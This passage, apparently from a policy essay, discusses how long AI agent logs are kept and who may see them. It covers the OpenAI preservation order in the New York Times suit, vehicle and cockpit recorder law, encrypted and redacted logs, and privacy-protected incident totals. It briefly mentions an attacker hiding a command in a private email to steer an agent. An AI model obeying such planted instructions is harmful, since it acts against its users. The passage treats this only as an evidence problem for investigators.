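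The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains named by the plaintiffs, many of them news sites.

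The parties also fought over which logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In January 2026 Stein upheld orders to give the plaintiffs a de-identified sample of 20 million. Wang had rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more in March.

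OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say the sample is skewed. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, that deletions had continued after the May order, and that heavy redaction had made the sample "unusable". OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

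Both sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not ruled as of 2 November.

The May order had no severity threshold and was not tied to any particular event. If someone asked ChatGPT about a medical test in June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still had to keep it because of a dispute about newspaper articles. The exemptions depended on which product a customer had bought, not on how sensitive the conversation was. A safety hold with the same exemptions would miss many business agents with access to valuable systems.

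The list of domains suggests that a narrower hold was workable, although it would have missed articles that ChatGPT reproduced for ordinary users. But nobody had a rule for a narrower hold ready in May, when OpenAI was still deleting logs and Wang had already asked about narrower options. With a rule written in advance that set an event to start the hold and a date to end it, a judge would not have to choose between keeping everything and losing evidence.

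Ending the hold sooner would probably not have protected the people in the 20 million conversations. The conversations seem to have come from OpenAI's ordinary archive, and Lightcap wrote in October 2025 that nobody outside the company would receive the held data "at this time".

### Who may use a car's or cockpit's recorder

US law protects crash data in cars mainly through ownership. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or, if someone leases the vehicle, to that person. Anyone else can retrieve it only in certain situations:

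- a court or an administrative authority authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents;
- federal officials need it for an authorised safety investigation or inspection;
- emergency services need it to arrange medical help;
- researchers need it to study traffic safety, and do not disclose the owner's identity.

The act covers only the recorder, not the data that a connected car sends to its manufacturer.

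Ownership works fairly well for a few seconds of speed and braking data from a car with one owner, but an agent's log has no obvious owner. The user wrote the request, the deployer and developer each hold part of the record, and the sister's email is in it too. If the deployer owned the log, a client who had lost money would need the deployer's permission or a court order to see it. A list of permitted uses would be easier to apply to agent logs than ownership.

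Aviation law places such limits on cockpit voice recordings, which capture everything the crew say, including private remarks. Federal law forbids the NTSB to publish the recording, though the agency releases the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a party can obtain the recording only if the judge reviews it privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then restrict who hears it. Under its own rules, the FAA does not use these recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

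The EU's Regulation 996/2010 also reserves cockpit recordings for safety investigations, unless the competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

Limits on use can make longer recording easier to accept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The voice recorder stored only two hours of audio and recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Later that year Congress voted to require 25-hour recorders on airliners.

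A law could offer a similar bargain for agents by requiring companies to keep logs for longer and barring them from using the extra data for advertising, training models or disciplining staff. Keeping the logs out of unrelated lawsuits would be harder, as the New York Times case suggests. A complete ban on using them in court would also hurt victims, who might have no other evidence.

### Technical ways to limit exposure

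Encryption can keep a log sealed until an event triggers a review. The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues uses a master secret to generate a key for each batch of entries, then uses each batch key to generate a separate key for every entry. These calculations can't be reversed, so an auditor who receives the key to one entry cannot work out the others. A company could open three entries out of a thousand and leave the rest sealed.

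This protection depends on cooperation. A court that obtained a batch key could open every entry in the batch, and a company with the master secret can read everything at any time. Tool names and times stay unencrypted. A law could require the company to split the secret with an outside body, so that neither could open the log alone. Investigators would still have to know which entries to request, and a narrow selection can leave gaps, as happened with OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR and Redwood Research.

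A company can also erase an encrypted entry by destroying its key, which makes even forgotten backup copies unreadable. The fingerprints in the hash chain stay intact, so the erasure does not look like tampering. But the batch key can regenerate the entry's key, so the erasure isn't complete until the batch key is destroyed too. Before destroying it, the company has to save the keys to any entries it still needs. In this design the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the company would also have to replace the master secret.

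Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether someone could link the remaining metadata to a person. Destroying keys can also destroy evidence very quickly, so a preservation hold would have to cover the keys.

Ezell and colleagues favour redacted logs for incident reports. Redaction limits who sees private material, but someone still has to keep the originals for investigators. The company usually does the redacting, and it may remove the most important evidence, even in good faith. If an attacker hid a command in a private email, deleting that email from the report also deletes the evidence of what caused the incident. An outside reviewer could check for this by comparing a sample of redactions with the originals.

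Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using fixed categories instead of narrative text, with different amounts of detail for the public, experts trying to reproduce the incident, and courts. They also discuss releasing only totals with random noise added, a method called differential privacy. If each person can add at most one report to a total, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 0.5, the published total is within about 6 of the true total 95% of the time.

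That much noise hardly affects a count of 2,000 deletions, but it could hide a single case of sabotage. Hiding whether a company that filed up to 50 reports had filed any at all would require 50 times as much noise, giving a margin of about 300. Rare combinations of categories are therefore a problem, because they either identify someone or are hidden by the noise.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe another attack on exact totals, in which a rival files fake reports to learn about a competitor's incident. If an authority published totals only for categories with at least ten reports, the rival could file nine and see whether a total appeared. Adding random noise to the totals makes this harder. But even a total that posed no privacy risk would not show victims what happened to their data.

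### How much each position keeps

The table below uses the earlier example of 10 million runs a day, which produce 3.65 billion logs a year. It assumes 100 reviewable events a day, the same rough mix of severity and 100 logs for each case. Only the higher figure in the last row includes false alarms.

| Position | Logs kept for cases each year | How long | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven harm | About 120,000 | Until the review ends | Victims, users and people in their files |
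| Observable proxy | Up to 2.1 million, plus logs from ordinary restores | Until the review ends | Customers and staff of any company that restores data or cancels a password |
| Dangerous conduct | 630,000–920,000 | Until the review ends | People whose data was in the run, even if nobody was hurt |
| Wide reporting | Up to 3.65 million, plus 365,000 from a random sample of one run in 10,000 | As long as the authority needs them | Anyone in a reported or sampled run |
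| Separate thresholds | 3.65 million, or 369 million if every false alarm causes a hold | Usually 90 days; years for serious cases | Mostly people in runs where nothing serious happened |

The figure that makes proven harm look like the most private threshold is misleading, because harm can take months to prove and companies would have to keep the logs until then. If they extended their default retention from 30 days to six months, the number of logs in storage at any time would rise from 300 million to about 1.8 billion, nearly all of them from harmless runs. Without the extension, the logs would often be deleted before the trigger fired.

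Separate thresholds could keep the default at 30 days. Even if every false alarm triggered a hold, they would add at most 91 million logs at any one time. If a second check quickly released most of the false alarms, as in the earlier example, they would add only about 1.7 million. But the holds would come too late for cases like Anthropic's January break-in, which went unnoticed for months.

Examining agent logs intrudes on privacy, as storing them does. To catch dangerous conduct that nobody complains about, software has to examine every run, including those that involve a family holiday or a sister's email. Many people would object to that even if the company deleted the log the same evening. Random sampling exposes fewer people, but human reviewers may read the logs of users whose agents have done nothing suspicious. If one run in 10,000 were sampled, someone who used an agent ten times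 a day would have about a 31% chance of having at least one run selected in a year.
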